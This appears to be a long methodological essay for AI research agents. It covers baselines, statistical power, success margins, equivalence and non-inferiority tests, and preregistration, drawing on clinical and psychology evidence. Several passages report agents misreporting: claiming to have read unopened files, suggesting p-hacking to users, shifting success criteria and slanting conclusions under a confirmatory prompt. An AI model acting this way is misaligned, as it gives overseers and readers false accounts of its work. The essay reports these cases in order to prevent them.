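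The same weakness affects tools that learn from the literature. *AgentExpt* (2025) recommends baselines using a database of what 108,825 accepted papers compared themselves with. This should stop an agent from missing the common baselines, but it would be less likely to suggest the two random-walk methods that recommender researchers had overlooked, because a method that few papers use rarely appears in such a database.

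A better approach is to ask what beating each opponent would show. Three opponents cover most cases:

| Baseline | What beating it shows | In the sorted-text experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Trivial | The model has learned something and the scoring works | A predictor that knows only how common each byte is |
| Simple | The new idea adds something to what a cheap method can do | The same model on shuffled text, and on text sorted by length alone |
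| Best known | The method advances the field | The best published way of choosing or ordering training text, within the same five minutes |

The baselines include text sorted by length because it is easy to overlook a missing simple method. If putting short passages first works as well as putting easy passages first, the agent has no evidence that difficulty matters.

Each baseline then needs the same treatment as the new method. In *REFORMS*, a checklist of 32 questions for scientists who use machine learning, Kapoor, Cantrell and colleagues (2023) ask authors to justify their baselines and report how they tuned their models. They warn that a baseline may be weak if researchers selected it by a different procedure from the new model. The agent should give both methods the same information, computing time and number of trials, search a sensible range of settings, and use validation data to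 choose the best settings for each. The criterion for the sorted-text experiment, for example, allows twenty development runs for each method.

The agent should also run the baseline first and get it to its published or usual score before trying anything new. It would then catch faults like the barely trained network that Fei and colleagues describe, or the baseline with its reward set to zero, before it has a result to protect. It would also finish tuning the baseline before it knew how much tuning would let the baseline beat its own method.

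### Does a strong baseline kill young ideas?

A promising new method may start out behind established ones that many people have worked on for years. If an agent must beat the best known score or give up, it will discard ideas that needed another month of work. Giving each method the same tuning budget only partly solves this, because twenty trials are more likely to find good settings for AdamW, where such settings are already common knowledge, than for an optimizer that nobody has used before.

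But whether an agent has to beat a strong baseline, rather than just run it, depends on what the agent claims. If it claims that sorting the training data helps a small model, the model trained on sorted data has to beat an equally tuned one trained on shuffled data. The agent has to beat the best published method only if it claims to have found the best way to train such a model. If its method beats the simple baseline but loses to the best known one, the agent can keep working on the idea and report both results, so that readers know how far behind the method still is.

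Some new methods still beat the baseline in a fair test. Even after the tuning by Wen, Hall and colleagues, a family of optimizers that treat a layer's weights as a matrix rather than as separate numbers trained small models about 1.3 times as fast as AdamW. The developers of Kimi K2, a large Chinese model, trained it with a variant of one of these optimizers. With the stronger baseline, researchers could distinguish this family from optimizers whose advantage came mostly from comparison with an untuned AdamW, and so see which new idea deserved more work.

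Weak baselines also waste effort that could have gone into better ideas. Gideoni and colleagues found that ShinkaEvolve and both simple procedures got stuck at the same value, 0.3521, on one of their nine problems. When the researchers restated the problem so that the programs could search a wider class of functions, all three reached a better value, 0.3482. Without the simple procedures for comparison, the researchers might have kept refining the search algorithm when the limit was how the problem was stated.

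The objection is harder to dismiss when researchers disagree about which method is best. Wen, Hall and colleagues found that Muon, a matrix-based optimizer, did best in many of their tests, but another team that benchmarked optimizers at about the same time ranked two AdamW-like methods above it. Wen, Hall and colleagues attribute most of the disagreement to batch size, the amount of text the model processes before each weight update. The other team had fewer processors and used smaller batches, which favour methods that average out noise. An agent with one graphics processor and five minutes per run may therefore need a different baseline from a laboratory with a hundred processors, and it should choose the method that is strongest under its own conditions.

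## How large an improvement should count as success?

When a new method slightly beats a well-tuned baseline, the agent has to decide whether that counts as success. It might take any of three numbers as the threshold. The expected gain is the agent's best guess at what the method will achieve. The smallest gain worth having depends on the resources the method requires and who would use it. The smallest detectable gain depends on how much scores vary between runs and how many runs the agent makes.

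An agent might expect a gain of 1 point, consider any gain above 0.5 worthwhile, and plan an experiment that can reliably detect only gains of 2 points or more. That experiment will probably miss the gain even if the agent's guess is exactly right.

### What four runs can detect

An experiment's statistical power, its chance of detecting a real effect of a given size, grows with the number of runs. Suppose an agent runs each method n times, compares the averages, and calls the difference real if luck alone would produce one that large less than 5% of the time. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true gain of δ, it needs

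n = 2(1.96 + 0.84)²σ² / δ²

runs of each method, where σ is the standard deviation of the scores between runs. The 1.96 keeps false alarms at 5%, and the 0.84 provides the 80% power. If σ is 1 point, detecting a 2-point gain takes about 4 runs per method, and detecting a 0.5-point gain takes about 63.

| Runs per method | Gain detectable with 80% power | Power if the true gain is 0.5 | If it is 1 | If it is 2 |
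|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.0 points | 11% | 29% | 81% |
| 16 | 1.0 | 29% | 81% | over 99% |
| 63 | 0.5 | 80% | over 99% | over 99% |

An agent that makes four runs of each method will reject an idea that improves results by 0.5 points about nine times in ten. The agents in CRUX that dropped ambitious ideas after one small test may have been doing this. With four runs, the observed difference has to reach about 1.4 points to count as real, so a 0.5-point gain that passes the test will look almost three times as large as it is.

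The formula is slightly optimistic for very small experiments because it assumes that the agent knows σ. If the agent instead estimates σ from the same four runs and uses a standard t-test, the power to detect a 2-point gain falls to about 65%, and the agent needs a fifth run to bring it back to 79%. *How Many Random Seeds?* (Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer, 2018) explains these calculations for reinforcement learning researchers and warns that the error rates can be wrong when the scores don't fit a test's assumptions.

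Researchers still sometimes use too few runs to detect a large improvement. *Procedural Adversarial Learning* (2026) compared a new training method with four baselines, using five seeds each, and found no significant difference in one noisy environment. In a simulation based on the noise in those runs, if the baselines' worst cases were 1.5 times as large as the new method's, five seeds would detect the difference only 33% of the time, ten seeds 69% and fifteen 84%. With fifteen seeds, the new method beat every baseline (p < 0.002). Adding runs after a failed test raises the chance of a false positive, but that is unlikely to explain a result this strong.

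### Wishful targets in clinical trials

Clinical researchers have made the same mistake. A trial's target difference, or delta, is the difference it is designed to detect. *Delta inflation* (Aberegg, Richards and O'Brien, 2010) reviewed 38 trials of treatments for critically ill adults from five leading journals, all with death as the main outcome. On average, the trials' designers had predicted that the treatment would cut the death rate by 10.1 percentage points, but the actual reduction averaged 1.4 points. Only two treatments did as well as predicted, and only seven of the trials found a significant benefit.

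The designers had a reason to be optimistic, because a trial with a larger delta needs fewer patients. In one of Aberegg and colleagues' examples, a trial needs 1,076 patients for a 90% chance of detecting a fall in the death rate from 50% to 40%. Lowering that chance to 80% would reduce the number of patients by 260, while assuming a fall of 15 points instead of 10 would reduce it by 596. The researchers suspect that many teams first work out how many patients they can recruit and then choose the delta to match, a practice the paper calls "sample size calculations in reverse". Only five of the 38 trials justified their delta.

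Some of these treatments may not work, and 17 did worse than the comparison. But the trials often couldn't distinguish a useless treatment from a modestly useful one. In 31 of the 38, the 95% confidence interval (the range of true effects compatible with the data) included a reduction of 3 points, which was considered worth looking for in one of the trials. If a treatment saved 1.4 more patients in every hundred, the 1,076-patient trial would detect it about 7% of the time.

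Researchers have kept setting optimistic targets since that warning, and not only in intensive care. Jansen, Groenwold and Dekkers (2025), in *The role of research ethics committees in addressing optimism in sample size*, followed 50 trials in various fields that a Dutch ethics committee had approved between 2015 and 2018. In 40 of them (80%), the target was larger than the effect the trial went on to find, whereas unbiased targets would be too high only about half the time. They cite other studies that found figures of 82%, 83% and 90%. The median target was 0.60 standard deviations and the median result was 0.43, an effect that takes about twice as many patients to detect as one of 0.60.

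Outside review hardly helped. The committee commented on nine of the 50 sample-size calculations, mostly to correct errors or ask for missing details, and asked only three teams to justify their assumptions. An agent's reviewer could make the same mistake by checking the arithmetic without questioning the hoped-for improvement. Agents need that assumption checked because language models' forecasts of experimental gains also tend to be too large.

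### A gain worth having

In the British *DELTA2 guidance on choosing the target difference*, Cook, Julious and colleagues (2018) distinguish an important difference, which matters to patients, doctors or whoever pays, from a realistic one, which past evidence makes plausible. They advise that a definitive trial should target a difference that is important to at least one of these groups, and mention an argument that it should always be realistic as well.

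Several of their recommendations also apply to research agents. They advise against using the noise in the measurements to decide what difference is important, and treat ready-made effect sizes such as "half a standard deviation" as a last resort. They also recommend recalculating the sample size under different assumptions. They say a small pilot study can supply the standard deviation but is usually too small to show what effect is realistic. For example, with two pilot runs of each method and a standard deviation of 1 point, the estimated gain has a standard error of 1 point, which is too large to show whether a gain of 0.5 points is realistic.

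One of the methods *Making 'null effects' informative* favours is to tie the difference to something people already understand. It gives the example of patients with lower back pain who mark their pain on a 100-millimetre line. They begin to say they feel "slightly better" rather than "equal" when the mark moves by 9 millimetres.

Training time can play the same role for a language model. *modded nanoGPT WR* (djdumpling, 2026) describes an entry to a contest to train a small model to a fixed loss as fast as possible. (Loss measures prediction error, here in nats, and one nat is about 1.44 bits.) Cutting 30 of the previous record's 1,440 scheduled steps saved 1.64 of its 80.4 seconds and raised the loss by 0.00375 nats. At that rate, lowering the loss by 0.001 nats takes about half a percent more training time. If sorting the text added 2% to the training time in this set-up, it would have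 to lower the loss by nearly 0.004 nats to make up for the added time.

OpenAI set a minimum gain for new records in Parameter Golf, a contest to train the best language model that fits in 16 megabytes. OpenAI's *What Parameter Golf taught us* reports that the contest drew more than 2,000 submissions in eight weeks and that the vast majority of submitters mentioned coding agents. The rules in *record submissions* required a new record to beat the old one by at least 0.005 nats, with enough runs to show at p < 0.01 that the gain was at least that large.

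Showing that a gain exceeds a margin takes many more runs than showing that a gain exists. With a standard deviation of 1 point, an agent needs about 16 runs per method to show that a true gain of 1 point is more than zero, but about 63 to show that it is more than 0.5. The rule in the sorted-text example is looser because only the observed average has to reach the margin, so a method whose true gain equals the margin passes half the time. An agent should decide whether it wants to claim "sorting helps" or "sorting helps by at least this much" before it calculates how many runs it needs.

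### Showing that a gain is too small to matter

Finding no significant gain may not justify the conclusion that an idea doesn't work, though agents are often inclined to report it that way. In *Equivalence Tests*, Lakens (2017) found the words "no effect" in 108 articles in one psychology journal, and almost all had drawn that conclusion from a non-significant result.

An experiment can't show that an effect is exactly zero, but it can rule out an effect large enough to matter. The researcher first chooses the smallest effect size of interest, which is the smallest gain worth having, and then runs an equivalence test made up of two one-sided tests. If the smallest effect size of interest is 0.5 points, one test must reject a true difference of −0.5 or lower, and the other must reject a true difference of +0.5 or higher. At the 5% level, this is the same as checking that the 90% confidence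 interval lies entirely between −0.5 and +0.5.

Combined with the usual test against zero, this gives four possible verdicts. The examples below assume a standard deviation of 1 point, and their verdicts hold even with the wider 95% interval:

| Runs per method | Observed gain | 95% interval | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 63 | 0.9 | 0.55 to 1.25 | Real and worth having |
| 63 | 0.1 | −0.25 to 0.45 | No gain worth having |
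| 400 | 0.25 | 0.11 to 0.39 | Real but too small to matter |
| 4 | 0.6 | −0.79 to 1.99 | Undecided |

Agents are most likely to report the result in the last row as a failure. The observed gain is larger than the smallest worthwhile gain, and the experiment has ruled out almost nothing.

A useful negative result takes about as many runs as a positive one. According to Lakens, if the true difference is zero, an equivalence test with limits of ±0.5 standard deviations needs 70 runs per method for 80% power. An agent that only needs to rule out a worthwhile gain can drop the lower limit, which reduces the number to about 50. Lakens gives the example of a psychology experiment in which seeing organic food seemed to make people judge others more harshly. A replication with 184 people found no significant difference, and Lakens shows that it also ruled out any effect larger than 0.384 points on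 a seven-point scale.

When nobody can say how large an effect would matter, Lakens suggests using the smallest effect that the available resources can detect. This comes close to the reverse calculation that Aberegg and colleagues criticised. Lakens's approach does no harm if the researcher reports only that effects above that size are unlikely. But an agent limited to four runs would set its limits at about ±2 points, and might then dismiss a 0.5-point gain as too small to matter without ever having asked whether it would be useful.

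### When the new method only has to keep up

Some methods don't need to score higher than the existing one to succeed. A cheaper drug or a faster training recipe is useful if it is nearly as good, and a non-inferiority test checks whether it is. The researcher names the largest acceptable loss, called the non-inferiority margin, and the method passes if the data rule out a larger loss.

If the margin is too generous, even a trivial method can pass as "no worse than the baseline". This could happen if the baseline scores 2 points higher than the trivial method and the agent accepts a loss of up to 3 points. Extra runs don't help, because they make a poor method within the margin more likely to pass. With a margin of 2 points and a standard deviation of 1, a method that is truly 1 point worse passes about 41% of the time with four runs per method and almost always with 63.

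The speed contest that djdumpling entered works much like a non-inferiority test. An entry has to be faster, and its average loss has to stay below 3.28. The previous record averaged 3.2794, so a new entry could be worse by only about 0.0006 nats. djdumpling's team changed the model's attention layers and cut 30 steps, which saved 0.55 seconds with an average loss of 3.2787. Cutting the same 30 steps without changing the model saved three times as much time, but the loss rose to 3.2832, above the limit. If the limit had been 3.285, that entry would have been the best of these, even though it contained no new idea.

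It is easy to confuse beating the contest's threshold with beating the previous record. djdumpling reports p ≈ 0.0014 for the improvement in loss over the previous record, but the p-value calculated from the published averages and standard deviations is about 0.2. The 0.0014 matches a test of whether the new loss is below 3.28, which is what the contest required. The entry reached the required loss faster than the previous record did, but these runs don't show that it predicts text better.

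A fixed limit also prevents a slow decline. If each new method may be 0.5 points worse than the one before, ten successive methods can lose 5 points in total, even though each was judged as good as the last. The worst rule is to call a method as good as the baseline because the difference isn't statistically significant. With four runs, a method that is half a point worse would pass that test about 89% of the time, and it would pass even more often with fewer runs.

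### Measure the noise, then set the margin

A research agent can achieve much higher statistical power than a hospital can. If a training run takes five minutes, running each of two methods 63 times takes ten and a half hours on one graphics processor. But the agent doesn't know σ in advance, and σ differs widely between tasks.

*Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (2026) used the same sample-size formula for speech models. On one measure of fairness, detecting a difference of 0.5 takes five runs per configuration for ethnic groups and 94 for accents. Training on 960 hours of speech instead of 460 reduced the number for ethnic groups from five to one. These figures are rough because the paper estimated the noise from only six runs, but they show that an agent can't reuse a noise estimate from another task.

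The error bar that papers usually print reflects only the limited number of test questions, so it can't substitute for measuring how much the result would change if someone trained the model again. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) retrained a model with only the seed changed and found that the results varied by about twice the usual error bar. Adding test questions would not have reduced this variation between training runs.

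Estimating noise from the results of different experiments can also go badly wrong. *Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?* (2026) tested combinations of changes to small language models and first estimated the noise from the spread of the changes' effects, assuming most changes had no effect. This gave a standard error of 0.0102 nats for each effect. Repeated runs of the same configurations gave about 0.0018 for the same single-seed design, so the first estimate would have hidden many real effects. The study then ran a second seed and set a margin of 0.0043 nats. A margin of about 0.0027 would have been enough for a single comparison, but the study made 15, which increased the chance that at least one would pass by luck.

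Repeating the baseline is the simplest way to measure the noise, and the agent needs those runs anyway. Repeating everything would have cost about $7,500, so *Analyzing and Mitigating Cost-Inefficient Behaviors in Coding Agents* (2026) ran each baseline three times before deciding which effects to treat as robust. Three runs give only a rough estimate, since the true standard deviation could plausibly be anywhere from half to six times the estimated one. With ten runs, which *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) suggests for a pilot, that range narrows to between about 0.7 and 1.8 times the estimate.

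The agent could then proceed as follows:

1. Run the tuned baseline about ten times, changing only the seed, and calculate the standard deviation.
2. Choose the smallest gain worth having from what the method costs and what the gain would be used for.
3. Use the formula to find the number of runs, and repeat the calculation with a standard deviation nearly twice as large.
4. If that is too many runs, find a less noisy measure or make a more modest claim, but don't raise the margin to fit the budget.
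5. Write down which results would count as success, as no gain worth having, and as undecided.

In the sorted-text example, the standard deviation and the margin are both 0.002 bits per byte. Reliably detecting a gain of that size takes 16 runs per method, which can be done in two hours and forty minutes. If the noise is 1.8 times the pilot estimate, it takes 53 runs per method. The five runs in the original criterion were enough for a true gain of 0.003, but a true gain of 0.002, which the agent had called worth having, would have failed the criterion half the time.

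An agent should use the noise in its experiment to decide how many runs to do, not how large a gain has to be to matter. Machine-learning papers often fail to separate these two questions. *Language-Specific Effects of Tokenizer Choice in Multilingual Language Models* (2026), for example, treats an overall difference as larger than run-to-run variation if it is about twice the standard deviation of the difference between two identical runs. That is a sensible way to decide whether a difference is real, but an agent that used it as its success margin would require a huge gain when the experiment was noisy and accept a trivial one when it was very precise.

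Repetition doesn't correct a biased comparison either. *BOXBOX* (2026) describes an agent that kept mistaking warm-up effects for faster code. It was later instructed to warm up the old and new versions the same way, alternate runs of each, and then compare their medians. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) reports that agents tested new optimizers without first retuning the learning rate, and sometimes stopped runs before the learning rate had finished falling, which was too early to see a method's final score. Doing 63 such runs instead of four would make an agent more confident in wrongly rejecting a good optimizer.

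### Looser rules during development

An agent makes hundreds of small decisions before its final experiment and can't do 63 runs for each. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) finds that a few attempts are enough to pick a good piece of work to deliver, but ranking the set-ups that produced it takes tens of runs.

Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, worked out how strict such a decision should be. In their loops, a language model rewrites its own instructions and keeps a rewrite that scores better on a small test. With independent noise, the best threshold for a single decision is

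τ = −μe² / s²,

where μ is the average true effect of a proposed change, s is the standard deviation of those effects, and e is that of the measurement noise. If changes are as likely to help as to harm, μ is zero and the loop should keep anything that scores higher. If the average change does harm, the threshold rises with the noise. For example, if the average change costs 0.2 points, the effects have a standard deviation of 0.5, and the agent compares single runs whose scores have a standard deviation of 1, then e² is 2 and the threshold is 1.6 points.

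In Hu and Tang's experiments, none of the rules tested did better over whole runs than keeping every apparent gain, even though only 4–39% of proposals after the first rewrite were improvements, which should have favored stricter rules. The loops' own scores were too high by 13 to 20 points when the test had 16 questions and by 1 to 5 points when it had 256. Comparing the first and last instructions on 64 fresh questions removed the bias on average, but a single estimate was still off by about 6 points. An agent can therefore be fairly lenient about which changes it keeps during a run, but it would need several thousand fresh questions to claim a final gain of 2 points.

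## What does fixing the criterion before the experiment prevent?

An agent that chooses a strong baseline, a sensible margin and enough runs can still mislead its readers if it can change any of these after seeing the results. Preregistration removes that freedom by having the researcher file a dated plan beforehand, usually in a public registry.

A Registered Report goes further than preregistration by moving peer review before the experiment. As Chambers and Tzavella (2021) describe the format, reviewers first assess the question, hypotheses, methods and analysis plan. If they approve, the journal promises to publish the paper whether or not the results support the hypotheses, as long as the researchers follow the plan and interpret the results fairly. Unlike preregistration, which commits only the researcher, this also prevents the journal from rejecting a paper because it found no effect.

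### Twenty chances to find nothing

Suppose the sorted-text experiment finds no difference in the average score. The agent could report the score on computer code instead, which is outcome switching. It could also write in its introduction that it had expected sorting to help with code. Psychologists call this HARKing, short for "hypothesizing after the results are known". Or it could keep the original measure but leave out the one run where the sorted model did badly. This is selective analysis, or p-hacking when the aim is to get a p-value below 0.05.

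All of these give luck more chances. With 20 independent tests at the 5% level, the chance that a useless method passes at least one is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64, or 64%.

An agent that names one of the 20 tests beforehand keeps its chance of a false success at 5%. It can also register all 20 and count a test as a success only if p < 0.05/20 = 0.0025, which keeps the overall chance at about 5%. Readers can make this correction themselves only if they know that there were 20 tests, and they can't learn that from a paper that reports only the successful one. Twenty measures from the same experiment tend to rise and fall together, so the chance of at least one false success among them is below the 64% for independent tests. Twenty reruns with new seeds and new test data are much closer to independent.

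### Heart trials before and after registration

Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, collected 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on the main outcome. None of those 30 had registered in advance, and seven of the papers didn't specify a main outcome. All 25 trials published from 2000 onwards had registered, and only two (8%) found a significant benefit.

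The best evidence that registration mattered is that in 12 of the 25 registered trials, the treatment had a significant benefit on a cardiovascular measure other than the main one. If the investigators had been free to make one of those the main measure after seeing the results, the success rate would have looked much as it did before 2000.

Kaplan and Irvin don't claim that registration caused the decline. Every later trial registered and no earlier one did, so they can't separate the effect of registration from that of anything else that changed around 2000. Tougher comparison treatments are an unlikely explanation, because the share of trials with a placebo group hardly changed. But ordinary heart care improved, which leaves less for a new treatment to add, and the institute became more involved in designing the trials.

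The later trials also used harder outcomes. Going by Kaplan and Irvin's list, ten of the 17 early successes were on measures such as blood pressure, weight or the width of an artery, while 21 of the 25 later trials counted deaths or events such as heart attacks. This change in outcomes can't explain the whole decline, because among trials that counted deaths or events, successes still fell from 7 of 14 early trials to 1 of 21 later ones.

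### Fewer positive results

Psychologists have made similar comparisons. *An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) compared 71 Registered Reports with 152 ordinary papers, checking whether the first hypothesis in each came out as predicted. *Preregistration in practice* summarises two more comparisons, by Schäfer and Schwarz and by Toth and colleagues. *Study preregistration* (Wiseman and Watt, 2026) made a similar comparison for parapsychology, which has had its own registry for years.

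| Comparison | Positive results with registration | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Heart trials (Kaplan and Irvin) | 8% | 57% |
| Psychology, Registered Reports only (Scheel and colleagues) | 44% | 96% |
| Psychology, all preregistered papers (Schäfer and Schwarz) | 64% | 79% |
| Psychology, all preregistered papers (Toth and colleagues) | 48% | 66% |
| Parapsychology (Wiseman and Watt) | 16% | 46.6% |

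The largest gap in psychology is for Registered Reports alone. The other two psychology comparisons mix them with ordinary preregistrations and show a gap of 15 to 18 points, likely in part because journals still reject ordinary preregistered studies with negative results. Scheel and colleagues suggest that Registered Reports reduce this publication bias, false positives from flexible analysis, or both. Researchers may also reserve Registered Reports for ideas they doubt, which would widen the gap without any change in honesty.

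Parapsychology is useful here because most scientists think there is nothing to find. If they are right, studies that each run one test at the 5% level should succeed about 5% of the time. The registered studies succeeded 16% of the time, so either they ran several tests each, some flexibility remained, or some of the effects are real. The unregistered studies succeeded nearly three times as often as the registered ones.

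A low success rate isn't a virtue in itself, since an experiment with too few runs will also produce one, registered or not.

### Plans that nobody checks

Registration prevents outcome switching only if somebody compares the paper with the plan. *COMPare* (Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues, 2019) made this comparison for every trial that five leading medical journals published during six weeks of 2015. Of the 67 trials, 58 (87%) had discrepancies. The papers correctly reported 76% of the planned main outcomes and 55% of the planned secondary ones. They also included 365 new outcomes, more than five per trial, without identifying them as new.

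Goldacre and colleagues wrote to the five journals about all 58 trials. The journals published 23 of the letters, but two journals rejected every letter they received, even though all five had endorsed the reporting guideline that these papers breached.

The 87% includes harmless discrepancies, and Goldacre and colleagues didn't judge whether a switch made a treatment look better. They cite a review of earlier studies in which switching favoured significant results in about half the trials. They counted a switch as correct reporting if the paper declared it, and they declared two outcomes they had added to their own study.

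Psychologists also often deviate from their preregistered plans. Science's *A solution to psychology’s reproducibility problem just failed its first test* reports on 27 such plans from 2015 to 2017. The researchers deviated from every plan, and only one paper fully disclosed the deviations. *The Uptake of Preregistration*, a study of sports science, cites a check of 459 registered psychology studies, which found that 52% left out a registered hypothesis and 57% added an unregistered one. It also cites a study of 201 preregistered articles with open review histories, in which only 18% of reviewers or editors mentioned the registration.

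Most unreported changes to registered criteria are probably due to carelessness. The Transmitter's *Null and noteworthy reexamining registered reports* describes a check of brain studies, which found that the reported criteria matched, on average, only 60% of what the researchers had registered. Clayson, who did the check, thinks busy researchers don't bother to report small changes that they expect to make no difference.

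Goldacre's team took between one and seven hours to assess each trial, but language models can now do part of this work, and *RegCheck* (2026) is a tool for doing so. An agent therefore has time to check its own paper against its original criterion before delivering it.

### When may a criterion change?

Sticking to a bad plan helps nobody. *A systematic review of pre-registration in autism research journals* lists good reasons to deviate, including unforeseen events, mistakes or gaps in the plan, and assumptions that turn out to be false. For a research agent, four rules cover most cases:

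1. Record the change with a date, and note which results the agent had already seen.
2. Give a reason that would apply whichever method was ahead.
3. Disclose the change in the report, with the result under the original criterion beside the new one.
4. If the agent had seen the results, test the new criterion on fresh data before claiming success.

The second rule separates legitimate corrections to the test from changes motivated by the result. If the agent discovers that some test documents also appear in the training text, it should replace them, and it would have the same reason to do so whether sorted or shuffled text was winning. But if it removes computer code from the test set because the sorted models do badly on it, its only reason is the result.

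A simple table can satisfy the third rule. *From Assistance to Autonomy*, the protocol for a survey experiment about AI in surgery, commits its researchers to listing every deviation with the original decision, the change, the reason and the result under the original plan.

The fourth rule limits false success the most. In the first version of the sorted-text example, a useless method had a 40% chance of meeting the criterion on at least one of ten kinds of text. If the agent then registers that kind and repeats the experiment, the method has a 5% chance of passing again, so it passes both tests only 2% of the time. The second experiment needs new training runs as well as new documents, because a lucky seed that helped the existing models the first time would help them again.

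In *Adversarial Test-Hardening for AI-Written Code* (2026), one part of the experiment kept failing to run. Before the fifth attempt, the researchers wrote in the study's log of deviations that they would record the result as missing if it failed again. It did, and they followed the rule. *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) discloses a more doubtful decision, made after three runs had finished, to count the pilot as the first official run. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) discloses that the statistic it reports for one hypothesis was chosen after the results were visible. Disclosure lets readers discount that result, but under the fourth rule the hypothesis still needs a new test.

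A criterion can also limit what a researcher can claim from an otherwise good result. In *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, Dong (2026) had an AI agent run experiments on how many faulty programs an AI reviewer catches when it reads each one several times. Under the plan, the paper could say that the benefit of rereading had levelled off only if the eighth reading added less than one percentage point. It added 1.93 points, so the paper reports diminishing returns but no plateau. Dong also reports that five other registered hypotheses failed by their own rules.

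### Running first and registering later

A clinical trial takes years, so a registration dated before the first patient enrolls is good evidence that nobody had seen the results. Registering a five-minute training run gives no such assurance, because an agent could try forty versions of an experiment, register the one that worked, and then run it again.

*Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) addresses this problem for behavioural studies that use language models in place of human subjects. Running another version of such an experiment costs "seconds and pennies". To show how much the choice of version matters, Vaccaro tested models for anchoring, the tendency to drift towards a number one has just seen. Combining nine models, three system prompts, three anchor sizes, three ways of presenting the anchor, five questions and two rules for outliers gave 2,430 versions.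 Depending on the version, the models showed stronger anchoring than people usually do, no anchoring, or the reverse.

In Vaccaro's preregistration template, researchers state the exact model versions and settings, the full text of every prompt, the rules for discarding unusable replies, and the main measure with its decision rule. Researchers who plan to check several models must name and report all of them. They can still adapt the plan to early results if they state in advance how they will do so, for example by lengthening the context by 500 tokens if pilot accuracy falls below 20%.

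To discourage researchers from running an experiment before registering it, the template requires them to disclose how many prompts and models they tried during development and to confirm that they haven't started collecting data. Vaccaro quotes Horton and colleagues, who see little benefit in preregistering an experiment that costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds. Vaccaro replies that low cost makes preregistration more necessary, because expense no longer limits how many variations researchers can try. That seems right, but both requirements depend on honesty, and Vaccaro concedes that researchers can lie.

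A signed statement works partly because the person signing it has a reputation to lose. It means less from an agent, particularly since agents often claim to have read files they never opened. Software should therefore ensure that the criterion is fixed before the experiment runs. The experiment command in *Adversarial Test-Hardening for AI-Written Code* will not run unless the protocol is byte-for-byte identical to the committed version. *FARS* (2026), a fully automated research system, gives its agent one experiment at a time, because an agent with the whole plan may change the success criteria or declare success on incomplete results. Someone outside the project should also keep the record of when the criterion was fixed. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* acknowledges that the timestamp in its own code repository is weaker evidence than an external registration would be.

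Users can also push an agent away from a fixed criterion. *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* (Daley, Gorbachev and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that helps Meta's staff analyse product experiments. In some sessions, the agent suggested p-hacking to users who wanted positive results, such as removing days with unfavourable readings. One user asked whether the result was significant in any seven-day period. Meta now audits finished sessions for such requests. Daley and colleagues would let the agent search anywhere when looking for a fault, but want launch decisions to rest on the metrics, success criteria and duration set before the experiment.

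### Registering for a model that doesn't exist yet

If researchers fix the criterion before the data exists, they can't peek at the data when choosing it. Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, apply this idea to research in which a language model does the measuring, such as labelling thousands of texts. The researcher finalizes the prompts using current models, then registers them with a rule for which future models qualify. The final analysis uses the first qualifying model released afterwards.

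Thomas and colleagues tested the idea on two questions with no effect to find. In one, models had to say whether peer reviews from 2020 were AI-written, although all of them predated public chatbots. In the other, models read two consecutive days of a person's food diary and judged which had fewer calories. In the full dataset, the second day had fewer calories half the time. The researchers tried 11 configurations of prompts and settings on 20 models, 14 released before they registered their own experiment in March 2026 and six after. A configuration counted as a hack if it labelled at least 3% of the reviews as AI-written or picked the second day in at least 53% of the pairs.

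Of the hacks found, 17 of the 23 on the first question and 32 of the 44 on the second failed on the next model. These totals include the researchers' own registered test on Grok 4.20, the first eligible model released after they registered. Six of the seven configurations that had hacked the previous model failed on Grok 4.20. Over the period they studied, a researcher would have had to wait an average of 14.5 days for a new model.

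The food-diary results also show that the method can't make up for a low threshold. According to the published table, 44 of the 184 usable combinations of model and configuration (24%) reached the 53% threshold. After a hack, the next model reached it in 12 of 44 cases (27%). A configuration that had worked on an old model was therefore hardly more likely than any other to work on a new one, which is the result the protocol is meant to produce. But about a quarter of attempts still reached the threshold when there was nothing to find, because with 100 pairs, coin flips reach 53% about 31% of the time. Thomas and colleagues chose this threshold to pick up small shifts, and note that a conventional 5% test would require 59%.

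The sorted-text experiment can be run without waiting for a new model. The scaffold could withhold the final test documents and random seeds until the agent has registered its plan, so that the agent can't run the final comparison in advance.

*Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (Bisht, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) proposes a public, machine-readable registry where AI systems would have to file every hypothesis before running a simulation or an automated laboratory test. The experiment's software could file it automatically, so skipping this step would have to be deliberate. The registry would also keep the failures, which journals rarely publish, so that future models could learn from them.

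A complete registry would help with the 64% problem too. If an agent filed 20 hypotheses and wrote a paper about the one that succeeded, anyone could find the other 19 and correct for them. But a registration date can't prove that no unregistered run came first, and Bisht and colleagues acknowledge that it would be hard to get everyone to use a central registry.

### The same estimates, a different verdict

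An agent can change its conclusions without changing its results. Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, asked two coding agents whether immigration reduces public support for social policy, a question that 73 human teams had already studied with identical data. The human teams' estimates had ranged from strongly negative to strongly positive. Claude Code, running Opus 4.7, and Codex, running GPT-5.5, each did the analysis 20 times with a neutral prompt and 20 times with a confirmatory prompt, which told them to explore defensible approaches and select the results closest to the hypothesis. In each run, the agent wrote a plan, the code and a conclusion.

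| | Claude Code, neutral | Claude Code, confirmatory | Codex, neutral | Codex, confirmatory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimates that significantly favour the hypothesis | 18.7% | 26.0% | 23.4% | 24.7% |
| Runs that conclude in its favour | 2 of 20 | 18 of 20 | 3 of 20 | 5 of 20 |
| Plans with an explicit decision rule | 11 of 20 | 8 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 3 of 20 |

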